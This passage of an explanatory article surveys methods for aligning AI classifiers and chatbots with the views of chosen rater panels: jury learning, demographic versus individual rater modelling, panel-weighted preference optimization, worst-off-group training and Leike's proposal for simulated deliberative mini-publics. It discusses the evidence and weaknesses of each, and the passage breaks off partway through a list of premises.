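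The jury's combined score matters more in practice than any single prediction. No comment in the data had twelve ratings, but 550 had ten, so the researchers treated each comment's ten raters as a jury and compared the average of their real scores with the average of their predicted ones. The mean error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. An average of ten scores depends a good deal on who the raters are, and only jury learning takes that into account.

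Averaging removes some of the error in the individual predictions, but less than it would if the errors were independent. Independent errors of 0.61 per person should shrink to about 0.19 for ten people (0.61 / √10). The error is instead 0.27, which suggests that the model often misjudges several jurors in the same direction on the same comment. The median can't remove that kind of error. An error of 0.27 is also larger than the margin of 0.1 in the example of the two moved seats, so prediction error alone could change a verdict that close.

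### Eighteen moderators choose their juries

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, and paid each $40. The moderators read sample comments from an imaginary social network and then filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers only 16 of the juries because two moderators used the option "Other" to mean "anyone", whereas in the dataset it refers to people who describe themselves that way.

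On average, the raters behind a label in the original dataset were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White members, or about nine seats in twelve, and 31.5 times as large a share of non-binary members. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. Many therefore gave extra seats to the people with most at stake instead of trying to reproduce the population of their communities or the country. This is a different idea of fairness from the one behind a representative sample.

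The researchers then ran these juries on the test comments. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's. These verdicts tended to be on more divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

The comparison changed the prediction method as well as the people, so the 13.6% cannot all be credited to the diversity of the juries. The two methods gave different scores even for juries with the dataset's own mix of raters, and divisive comments often lie close to the threshold, so almost any change of method would reverse some of them. Running jury learning with a jury that mirrored the dataset would have shown how much the moderators' choices added. The result also doesn't show whether the changed verdicts were better. The model predicted the views of the jurors the moderators wanted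 far more accurately than the ordinary classifier did (an error of 0.62 against 1.05), but nobody convened such a jury to compare its verdicts with the predicted ones.

The survey also asked how legitimate people found the two kinds of algorithm, meaning how willing they would be to defer to each and accept its authority. Gordon and colleagues report those answers in a supplement, along with a repeat of the study among ordinary users, and their main claims don't depend on them. They cite earlier work in which users found decisions by juries of platform members more legitimate, but those jurors had looked at the case themselves. The main study doesn't settle whether users would find predicted votes as legitimate.

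### A person's traits and their past ratings

The tests compared traits alone with traits plus the rater's identity, but left out identity alone, so they cannot show whether adding race or age improves the predictions of a model that already has a person's own ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on five datasets, in which 2,614 people had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The study trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, from the text plus a rater ID number, or from all of these together.

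Adding traits made the predictions somewhat better. Adding the ID number made them much better, and traits then brought no substantial further gain. The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in its training data, so their ID numbers couldn't help. Traits should still have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women with a college degree tend to rate, but the predictions were barely better than with the text alone.

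Traits had helped with familiar raters mainly by identifying individuals, whose ratings the model could then recall. Most of the gain came from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. Predictions did not consistently improve for people with common combinations. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), an earlier study led by Orlikowski, had also found no benefit from grouping raters by a single trait in the toxicity data. Its title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's opinion from their group's average.

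In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree with the 2023 study. They argue that the study used a separate output layer for each rater, with too few ratings per person (about 20) to train it, and that it looked at traits one at a time. Their method uses the full combination of traits and moves people's representations closer together when they give the same label to the same text. On the toxicity data, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with separate output layers and 0.486 for a model that used only the text and the majority label.

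The advantage in the last of these comparisons shrank with a different text encoder. The text-only model rose to 0.613, while the best model with traits stayed at 0.645. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the same switch left the two models only 0.008 apart, at 0.702 and 0.710. Almost everyone in the hate-speech test had also rated training texts, and the model had at least seven traits per person, so many combinations of traits could have identified individual raters there too. The result does show that traits can help when each person has supplied few ratings, but it does not show whether they help predict the votes of someone whose ratings were not in the training data.

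Even if traits added nothing to the predictions, a developer could still use them to decide who sits on the jury. For example, the developer could reserve seats for Black jurors, and the model would predict each juror's vote from that person's own ratings. But if a trait has little to do with how people rate, moving seats from one group to another will change few verdicts, and the argument for a diverse jury will rest more on the fairness of the procedure than on its results. In the toxicity data, some groups do differ on average, so a diverse jury can be defended on both grounds.

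### Language models that imitate a rater

Researchers still use jury learning as a baseline. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), for example, rebuilt it with a newer text encoder. The recent alternative is to show a general language model some of a person's past ratings and have it predict the next ones.

The best public comparison of such methods is a 2025 competition called Learning With Disagreements, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. One of its two tasks was to predict the label a particular rater gave a particular text. In the four datasets, raters judged whether a social media reply was ironic, how sarcastic a remark was, how close two questions were in meaning, and whether one sentence followed from another.

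| Dataset | Raters | Training ratings per rater | Error when guessing the commonest label | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Sentence follows | 4 | 361 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

For irony and for whether a sentence follows, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two, it is the average distance from the rater's actual rating, as a share of the scale. Predictions were good in the pools of four raters, where each person had supplied hundreds of ratings along with written explanations, which the leading systems used. The irony dataset is closer to what a jury would need, with hundreds of raters who each answered yes or no without explanation. On that dataset, only the winning system did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer,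 and it got about one more judgment in 37 right.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the winning system, which they describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They took the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and trained it first on more than 40 other datasets, many of which record human disagreement, and then on the competition data. To predict a rating, they give the model the rater's traits, as many of the rater's earlier ratings as fit in the prompt (between 16 and 35 on average), and the new text. They then read off the probability the model assigns to each possible label.

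They removed one input at a time to see which mattered. With a single earlier rating in the prompt instead of many, the error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 for sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 for questions with the same meaning. Without the person's traits, it stayed at 0.156 for sarcasm and rose from 0.119 to 0.122 for the questions. Traits made a statistically significant difference only for irony, and it was small (0.289 with them, 0.295 without). This agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found using a different method. The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relied on examples of each rater's past labels. The one exception among the entrants was a team with a smaller model, which found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions.

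A written profile of a rater doesn't work as a substitute if it is too general. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used a small language model to write a profile of a rater who had compared pairs of questions. According to the profile, this person tended to give high scores to paraphrases, which describes the task and would fit any competent rater.

Prompting is attractive for jury learning because a developer could add a juror by collecting a couple of dozen ratings, without retraining anything. The competition did not test this, because every rater in its test data had also appeared in the training data. Speed is also an obstacle. Sorensen and Choi's system took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to predict 18,693 irony ratings, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that rate, a hundred juries of twelve could take up to an hour and a half to judge a single comment, since they could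 require up to 1,200 predictions. Sorensen and Choi expect standard techniques to speed this up. Accuracy generally improved with model size, so the much stronger models of 2026 may do better than these results suggest.

### Dissenters are the hardest to predict

Developers usually set up a jury to hear from people whom the majority would outvote. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that models predict these people's ratings least accurately. They ran 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets and measured how often each rater disagreed with others who had judged the same text. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error grew by about 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the squared error. If predictions for a typical rater were off by 0.8, those for a rater who disagreed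 one standard deviation more would be off by about 1.

Raters who often disagree with others may hold consistent minority opinions, or they may be clicking at random, which no method could predict. The study cannot separate the two groups, so it may exaggerate how hard it is to predict people with consistent minority opinions. Still, a model that learns from many raters at once is likely to fall back on the common view when its predictions are uncertain. Where it does, a simulated jury chosen for its dissent will agree with the majority more than the real people would.

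Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many ratings a person had supplied and how well the methods predicted them. In the competition, too, sarcasm was easier to predict than irony, even with a quarter as many ratings per person. Neither result comes from removing some of a rater's ratings and measuring the effect, so they don't show that ratings are useless, and Sorensen and Choi's predictions did get worse when they left ratings out of the prompt. But a developer can't assume that collecting more ratings from an unusual juror will make that juror predictable.

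### Thin groups and fixed categories

The more precisely a developer describes a jury seat, the fewer people can fill it. The main test of jury learning included ratings from 11,262 people, who averaged about two test ratings each. Only 54 of them were Hispanic men with conservative views, so estimates for that group are shaky. Zhang and Çöltekin had the same difficulty with non-binary raters, who gave 64 ratings in one test set and 86 in the other, compared with more than 10,000 from men and women. Their model seemed to perform as well for non-binary raters as for others, but they caution against trusting this result because those few texts may have been easy ones.

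Gordon and colleagues' program rejects a juror specification if too few raters match it, and prompts the developer to collect more data. This rule excluded about 4% of the juror sheets in the moderator study. It avoids predicting votes from too little data, but it excludes the rarest combinations of traits in the data, and developers often most want to add people with those combinations.

A developer is also limited to selecting jurors by traits that the original questionnaire covered. If a chatbot's user asks for a joke about a neighbouring country, the most relevant jurors may be people with family there, but the developer can't select them if the questionnaire had no question about family origins.

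The jurors' opinions also stay fixed once the data is collected. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes changing the jury's membership over time. Each juror is a reward model fitted to one person's preferences, and new jurors join at regular intervals and leave after a set term. A longer term allows a larger jury, which represents the population more accurately, but the people behind the longest-serving jurors may have changed their views since joining.

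### The person who picks the seats

Jury learning lets developers choose whose views count, a choice that is hidden in ordinary training. Gordon presents this as its main benefit. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, he describes developers making that choice without having to collect a huge new dataset. Developers could also leave out a group that would object. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier.

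Searching for jury changes that would reverse a verdict makes such abuse easier. A user can learn from the search that a decision depended on two seats, but an operator can use it to find which two seats to change to get the decision they want. Even a jury that looks balanced may not prevent manipulation. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) suggests that someone who controls which raters judge which items can shift what a model learns, even when all the ratings are honest.

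Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries, let anyone try out alternatives, and let people affected by a decision challenge the choice of jurors, as lawyers can in US courts. These measures would expose an obviously stacked jury. They would help less against a company that picked a defensible jury because it knew how that jury would rule, and then blamed the jury for the outcome, so the researchers insist that the company remains responsible for its classifier's decisions.

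Openness can also reduce the raters' privacy. Outsiders need to know something about a jury's members to check it, and the name-tag effect shows that a few ordinary facts can be enough to single out one person. A record of that person's race, politics and predicted opinions on thousands of other comments goes well beyond what they agreed to, which was to label some comments for pay.

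## Training a model on the votes of a chosen panel

A developer can train the language model directly on comparisons that a chosen panel has already made, instead of predicting jurors' votes. Sana and colleagues call their method for this Democratic Preference Optimization.

### One panel, or every panel at once

The developer starts with a rater pool that does not resemble the population. The developer then sets quotas, or limits on how many panel members may come from each category, such as women or people over 65. Usually many panels satisfy the quotas. LEXIMIN, a procedure other researchers designed for citizens' assemblies, sets up a lottery over those panels. It makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the second least likely rater's, and so on. Raters who match on every quota attribute have equal chances.

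The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that skips the reward model. DPO adjusts the language model to make the answer a rater preferred more likely and the other answer less likely. The loss is high when the model favors the rejected answer.

Let L_i be the average loss over all the comparisons that rater i made, and let k be the size of the panel. Under the scheme that Sana and colleagues call Hard Panel, the developer draws one panel S and minimises

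L_hard(S) = (1/k) · Σ L_i, summed over the raters in S

Because L_i is an average, a panelist who made 500 comparisons gets no more weight than one who made 20. People outside the panel are given no weight.

The alternative, Soft Panel, keeps all the raters and weights each by π_i, the chance that the lottery picks them:

L_soft = (1/k) · Σ π_i · L_i, summed over the whole pool

For any model, the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The Hard Panel loss can be written as a sum over the whole pool, with each L_i multiplied by 1 if rater i is on the panel and by 0 if not. Over many draws, that multiplier averages π_i, rater i's chance of being on the panel, which gives the Soft Panel formula. The weights need no rescaling, because every panel has k members and the chances therefore add up to k.

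The equality concerns the loss, but a model trained on one panel can differ a good deal from a model trained on the average of all panels. Hard Panel fits the opinions of the people who were drawn, while Soft Panel uses more data and should depend less on who is drawn.

### Half the influence for two people

A developer might have a pool of ten raters, eight from group X and two from group Y, and want a panel of four with two from each group, perhaps because the groups are equally large in the population. Each member of X would then have a 2 in 8 chance (0.25) of a seat, and both members of Y would be certain to get one.

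| Group | Raters | Chance of a seat | Influence per rater | Influence of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0.25 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% |

If all ten raters counted equally, Y would have 20% of the influence. The panel raises its share to 50%, as the developer wanted, but the same two people supply all of it. If one of them misunderstands the task or holds opinions that are rare in Y, a quarter of the training signal misrepresents Y. Drawing another panel doesn't help, because both raters from Y sit on all 28 possible panels.

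Weighting also makes the whole average less precise. An average from these ten weighted raters is about as precise as one from 6.4 equally weighted raters, by a standard survey statistics formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). The quotas correct the balance between the groups, but learning more about what people in Y think would take more raters from Y.

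### A constitution as the yardstick

Sana and colleagues ran their experiment on the PRISM ratings of chatbot replies. They set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas included 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable comparisons.

To measure success, the researchers needed a statement of what the US public wants from a chatbot that came from people other than the PRISM raters. They took one from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them online. The participants were recruited to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced a constitution of 75 clauses.

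GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in all. Five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered every question: one for each panel scheme, one trained on all the comparisons weighted equally, one trained on a US-representative subset that PRISM's creators had marked, and the base model with no such training. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

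| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 53.0% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 50.1% |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 48.2% |
| None (base model) | – | – | 37.2% |

The Borda scores are win rates against the other four models. In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time and the model trained on the US subset 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat the all-rater model only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order with smaller Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the gaps were narrower. Hard Panel's lead over the US-subset model grew from about 4 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 6 at 3 billion and 8.5 at 8 billion.

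Sana and colleagues also combined the rankings using six methods, including Borda and Copeland. Hard Panel came first under each, so the result did not depend on which of the six was used. All six methods started from the same rankings by the same judge, GPT-5.2, so their agreement does not count as six separate confirmations. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings agreed well with each other, but no person checked whether it applied the clauses as the public panel would have.

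### Why Hard Panel beat Soft Panel

The theory gives no reason to expect the large gap between the two panel schemes. Both are meant to represent the same population, and Soft Panel has ten times as much data. If better representation were the main cause of Hard Panel's gain over the unweighted model, Soft Panel should have achieved most of that gain, but it achieved about a seventh of it.

One possible cause is repetition. Every model received 3,538 training updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice, Hard Panel's much smaller dataset about 20 times, and the US subset about 12 times. The two models trained on these smaller datasets did best. To test whether repetition explained this, Sana and colleagues stopped both early, once their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over the US subset fell only from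 8.5 to 7.9 points. But the shortened run still went through Hard Panel's comparisons about 12 times, so the test makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The weights may also have had less effect in practice than in the formula, because Sana and colleagues divide the loss in each small batch of comparisons by the batch's total weight. This keeps the updates at a comparable size but dampens the weighting. In a batch of one comparison, the weight would cancel out.

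Luck is another possible explanation, since the experiment drew only one panel. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they reflect variation among the judge's rankings, not how much the result would change with another 145 people. The most useful missing comparison is a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas. If it had done as well as Hard Panel, the quotas would have contributed little. Soft Panel's small advantage over the unweighted model is also hard to interpret, because it may have come partly or entirely from stopping prolific raters from counting more than others.

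### How representative the panel was

Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample. Another 27 were from the UK, and most of the rest were from other countries, so a British Catholic could fill a seat meant to represent American Catholics. Sana and colleagues accepted this because limiting the pool to US raters would have made it much smaller. But the mix of countries makes it harder to interpret Hard Panel's win over a subset chosen to represent the US.

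The quotas also applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of graduates even if every graduate on it was a man. The seven attributes did not include politics, although it may predict opinions about a chatbot's answers better than marital status does. The researchers also counted any difference between two scores as a preference, however small, which adds noise because many of PRISM's scores are unreliable. Some of that noise averages out over 57,750 comparisons, but less of it would for a panel with a tenth as many.

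Someone also has to choose the target population and the traits. There is no obvious reason, for example, for a chatbot used worldwide to follow the demographics of US adults. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) argues that the public should settle such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise a developer could present its own choice of weights as a technical detail.

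### Letting predicted voters pick the answer

In both panel schemes, people influence the model only through comparisons they have already made. Conitzer and colleagues proposed in 2024 to also hold a vote on new answers, which they call a simulated collective decision. This requires a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer, much as jury learning does for comments. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate answers, the prediction model predicts the ballots of a large, representative set of voters, and a voting rule picks the winner.

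The developer can collect many prompts with their winning answers and train the language model to imitate those answers, or run the vote for each user request and return the winner with no further training. If a user asks for a joke about a neighbouring country, the second method might involve drafting 16 replies and polling 145 predicted voters, which takes 2,320 predictions for one reply. But this method lets the developer change the electorate or the voting rule overnight and keep a record of each vote. The rule could also pick three winners, which the chatbot would present as a list of typical answers.

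Ordinary reward training combines preferences in roughly the way a Borda count does, whereas here the developer can apply any voting rule to the complete ballots. However, the ballots are predicted and may be wrong. Conitzer and colleagues describe each voter by a list of features, and expect predictions to hold only for people, prompts and answers like those in the training data. Demographic traits alone are weak predictors of an unfamiliar rater's votes, so a simulated electorate built from them could be demographically diverse yet vote nearly alike. Picking the top answer from many drafts also tends to favour answers whose support the model has overestimated.

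Researchers have since built several of the parts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method for predicting one person's vote. It gives a language model examples of an evaluator's earlier choices between chatbot answers. The model first predicts whether that person would have any preference between two new answers and, if so, predicts which one they would choose. If the model always had to pick one, a simulated vote would count indifferent people as supporting an answer.

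*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tests a method close to another of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals, which combines predicted ratings into a reward for training. The voters are whole groups, such as the people of a country. For each group, a small model predicts how its members would answer an opinion survey, and training rewards the language model for matching those predictions. The tests used multiple-choice surveys and models of at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers also scored the trained models against the predicted answers, so the results show how well a model can satisfy predicted groups. They are weaker evidence about whether the real groups would be satisfied, or about open-ended replies.

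### Training for the worst-off group

A representative panel corrects a skewed pool, but it does not protect a minority from being outvoted. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the quotas give it 5% of the influence. Some researchers therefore train the model to do better for whichever group it serves worst.

Suppose most users belong to group X and a fifth have roots in the neighbouring country and belong to group Y. The two groups rate three possible replies to the request for a joke, on a scale from 0 to 100:

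| Reply | Group X | Group Y | Average over users | Average with equal groups | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinginess joke | 90 | 20 | **76** | 55 | 20 |
| Rivalry joke | 70 | 50 | 66 | **60** | 50 |
| Refusal | 55 | 60 | 56 | 57.5 | **55** |

Averaging over users selects the stinginess joke, a panel with equal quotas selects the rivalry joke, and the worst-off rule selects a refusal. When the reply changes from the rivalry joke to a refusal, each member of X loses 15 points and each member of Y gains 10. The worst-off rule still selects the refusal even if only one user in a thousand belongs to Y.

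*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this rule into a training method. It fits a separate reward model for each group. If group membership is unknown, it assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats. Each later training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for changing the model too much.

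In their larger tests, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with opposed tastes. An ordinary reward model trained on ten majority raters for every minority rater predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how often each group would prefer its answers to the original model's. The table gives the lower of the two figures.

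| Training method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten-to-one data | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| One reward model, evenly split data | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |

It is fairer to compare MaxMin-RLHF with the middle row, because it also learned its groups from an even split. Most of its improvement over the top row could have come from balancing the data, as quotas do. The remaining advantage is between 1 and 6 points on a test of 50 prompts, where each prompt counts for 2 points.

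Small groups cause the same trouble here as in the example of the two raters from Y. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with minorities of different sizes, and found that the method served both groups comparably well only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to be useful. The paper proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data and using each group's own data only for the differences. For film reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69, while training on its true preferences would have reached 0.81. On mathematics problems, it helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. Both tasks used simple formulas in place of raters.

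It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, yet it can move that group from last place to first. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid reward scores by building the rule into DPO and giving more weight to groups whose choices the model fits badly. But the model will always fit a group badly if its raters click at random, so that group would keep getting extra weight without anyone benefiting. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too cautious and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between protecting the worst-off group and maintaining the average.

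Srewa and colleagues also take a middle course between a plain average and training only for the worst-served group. Every group keeps some weight, but a group whose recent score is 0.1 lower than another's (on a scale from 0 to 1) gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Compared with a plain average, this improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28%. In most of their tests, it also gave a better overall result than training only for that group.

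### Different answers for different groups

All these compromises become easier if the chatbot can answer each group differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a method that learns one policy for many groups, which may overlap, from a single comparison per user. The method compares what each group receives with the best fixed mix of answers for that group, so it doesn't require judging whether one group is worse off than another.

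They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 1.28 times the satisfaction it got from a method that serves everyone the same mix, but only 1.08 times the satisfaction it got from their method. To give the same guarantee to a group with 1% of users, their method needs roughly ten times as many comparisons in total as it does for a group with 10%.

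Coffee is also an easy case, because few people mind what a stranger drinks. Someone who finds the stinginess joke demeaning may object to the chatbot telling it to anyone, so showing that person a milder joke would not resolve the objection.

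## Simulated deliberation: the proposal and the case against it

A chatbot can answer many questions differently for different users, but some decisions have to apply to everyone, such as whether it may tell a demeaning joke at all. Leike's March 2023 proposal addresses such decisions. At the time, technology companies mostly made them alone; OpenAI's own staff, for example, wrote the content policy for its models. Leike wanted a process that would draw on the public's values and be cheap enough for a developer to use millions of times.

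### From recorded talk to simulated talk

The developer first collects value questions. Workers read chatbot conversations and flag those that may depend on values, such as ones involving politically sensitive statements, grey areas of the content policy or default behaviours that some users might dispute. They leave out mathematics problems and questions of fact.

The developer then records people of varied backgrounds deliberating on these questions, and trains a language model to imitate each person from a page or two about their life. Leike prefers these descriptions to demographic labels because people with the same labels often disagree. During the recorded deliberations, an AI assistant writes a neutral, Wikipedia-style briefing and answers factual questions. It can also facilitate, helping participants understand each other without taking sides. This is meant to remove differences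 in knowledge, so that the remaining disagreements are about values. But Leike admitted that the assistants of 2023 were not yet truthful enough for this role.

To answer a new question, the developer has copies of the model discuss it and combines their views into a decision. The copies' background texts can describe people who took no part in the recordings, or people who don't exist. This lets a developer include very rare combinations of experience, but nobody can check what an invented person would have thought. Leike therefore wants the developer to keep testing some results against real people, using those people's own background texts.

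### A button for disputing an answer

Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT reply that lets the user dispute it. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the reply was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion and join in. If the mini-public rejected the reply, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the chatbot's training data. A user who wanted privacy could have the result deleted instead. People who complained often would get no extra votes in these discussions, but they would still influence which replies were reviewed.

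Simulation would make deliberation much cheaper. A real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. At $300,000 each, a million would cost $300 billion. Leike estimated that, at 2023 prices, one dollar would pay for a simulated deliberation that would take people tens of hours. A real mini-public could write general rules for a chatbot but could not judge every training example to which the developer applies them. Leike wants people to keep making the important decisions and offers simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

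### Measuring the imitation

Leike considers ways to measure how good the imitation is. The standard measure in machine learning is how well the model predicts the recorded text, but this mostly tests whether it gets people's exact wording right, which matters little here. The developer could also ask the participants how well the model represents their values and their way of deliberating. Their answers would show whether they feel represented, though a copy that argues more eloquently than the original might score too well.

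The remaining option is to put the same question to a real mini-public and a simulated one, and compare their decisions. Leike thinks this comes closest to measuring what matters, because the simulation is supposed to reach the decision real people would have reached. Getting one person's argument wrong does little harm if the simulated group still reaches the same decision as the real one. This is the most expensive measure, since every test needs a real mini-public.

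The expense limits how much a developer can learn. Suppose a developer convenes 20 real mini-publics, at a total cost of $6 million, and the simulation reaches the same yes-or-no decision in 17 cases. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If the real groups approved the chatbot's reply in 16 of the 20 cases, a program that always answered yes would have done almost as well as the simulation. Two real mini-publics can also decide a close question differently, so even a good simulation may not match every decision. The developer would need to convene a second real group for each question to find out how often real groups disagree.

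### Compromise, ranked votes and quadratic votes

Leike suggests three ways to turn a simulated discussion into a decision. One is to let the copies talk until they reach a compromise, with an AI assistant proposing options that people might overlook. But some questions may have no workable compromise. The developer could make the copies more willing to compromise than real people are, but they would then imitate people less faithfully.

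Another option is an ordinary ranked vote by simulated people who have read all the discussions, but a small group with strong views tends to lose such a vote. Leike's remaining suggestion, quadratic voting, gives such a group more influence. Each voter receives a budget of credits to spend across many questions. Casting *v* votes on one question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

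Suppose twelve simulated people each have 100 credits to spend on a series of questions, including whether the chatbot should tell the joke about a neighbouring country's stinginess. Nine mildly favour the joke and spend 4 credits each to support it. The other three have family in that country and spend 81 credits each to oppose it.

| Voting rule | Votes for the joke | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
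| One vote per person | 9 | 3 | Tell it |
| Quadratic voting | 9 × 2 = 18 | 3 × 9 = 27 | Don't tell it |
| One vote per credit | 9 × 4 = 36 | 3 × 81 = 243 | Don't tell it |

The rising price of each extra vote keeps a single person from dominating. If only one person objected and spent all 100 credits, they would get ten votes, and the joke would still win 18 to 10. If each vote cost one credit, the same person would outvote the other side 100 to 36.

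Real voters can get around the rising price of extra votes by trading. An objector acting alone pays 81 credits for nine votes. If an indifferent neighbour agrees to help in return for a favour, each can cast six votes for 36 credits, for a total of twelve votes for 72 credits. Leike points out that such a black market is very hard to suppress among people, whereas a developer can simply prevent simulated voters from trading.

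Simulated voters have a different problem, because credits limit a voter only if they can also be spent on other questions, and the dispute button raises one question at a time. If every copy could spend its whole budget on that question, each would cast ten votes, and the joke would win 90 to 30, the same three-to-one margin as in a plain majority vote. To avoid this, the developer would have to give each copy a single budget for many questions. The model would then have to predict how much each person would give up on other questions to win this one, and recordings of people discussing one question at a time would contain little evidence of that.

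### Weaknesses that Leike concedes

As the joke example shows, the result can depend heavily on the aggregation rule, and Leike lists this among the proposal's drawbacks. He suggests repeating the simulation with different rules and participants. If 19 out of 20 runs agree, the exact setup probably matters little, but if only 11 agree, the developer has a good reason to ask real people. However, repetition won't reveal a bias that the simulated participants share, because the same language model simulates all of them.

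Stereotypes are one such bias. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily they appear. Its author asked a GPT model to write instructions for a chatbot on behalf of groups such as "Millennials" and "Women", and then to have the groups debate in pairs and merge their texts. The millennial speaker asked for more about technology and the women's speaker for more about inclusiveness. The merged text included both, and later rounds added the requests of the conservative and liberal speakers. The author conceded that the model did little more than combine everyone's ideas. The result would not help a developer decide whether to allow the joke. In Leike's design, each copy has a page or two about a person instead of a one-word label. That should reduce stereotyping, but the model may still fall back on stereotypes when the text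 doesn't cover the subject under discussion.

Leike also thought it would be technically difficult to simulate people learning about an unfamiliar subject and changing their minds. The discussion adds nothing to a vote if the copies never change their minds, but copies that give in to every fluent argument are also poor imitations, since people resist some arguments out of loyalty, experience or distrust. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation (2026)* later supported his concern when it simulated a South Korean deliberative poll and found that the copies matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Leike would eventually like the simulated people to reason better than their originals. But education tends to change people's values, so a better-informed copy may no longer represent the person it imitates.

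The last of these concessions concerns accountability. If a decision turns out badly, anyone can read the discussion to see what went wrong, and the developer can correct the data or the settings. But no person made the decision, so there is nobody to blame. One answer, which Gordon and colleagues gave for modelled juries, is that the company remains responsible because it chose to act on the result. That gives the public someone to blame, but it doesn't make the simulated participants answerable to the people they stand for. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* uses the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's term "descriptive representation" for the idea that people who resemble us should represent us. A copy may closely resemble a voter, but the voter cannot instruct it or remove it from office.

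### Why the losing side should accept the result

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. They had in mind systems that summarise public comments, draft consensus statements or predict how voters would judge a policy, but their argument applies equally to simulated mini-publics. Its main line has four premises:

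1. Democratic procedures exist above all to let people with conflicting values and interests live together in relative harmony.
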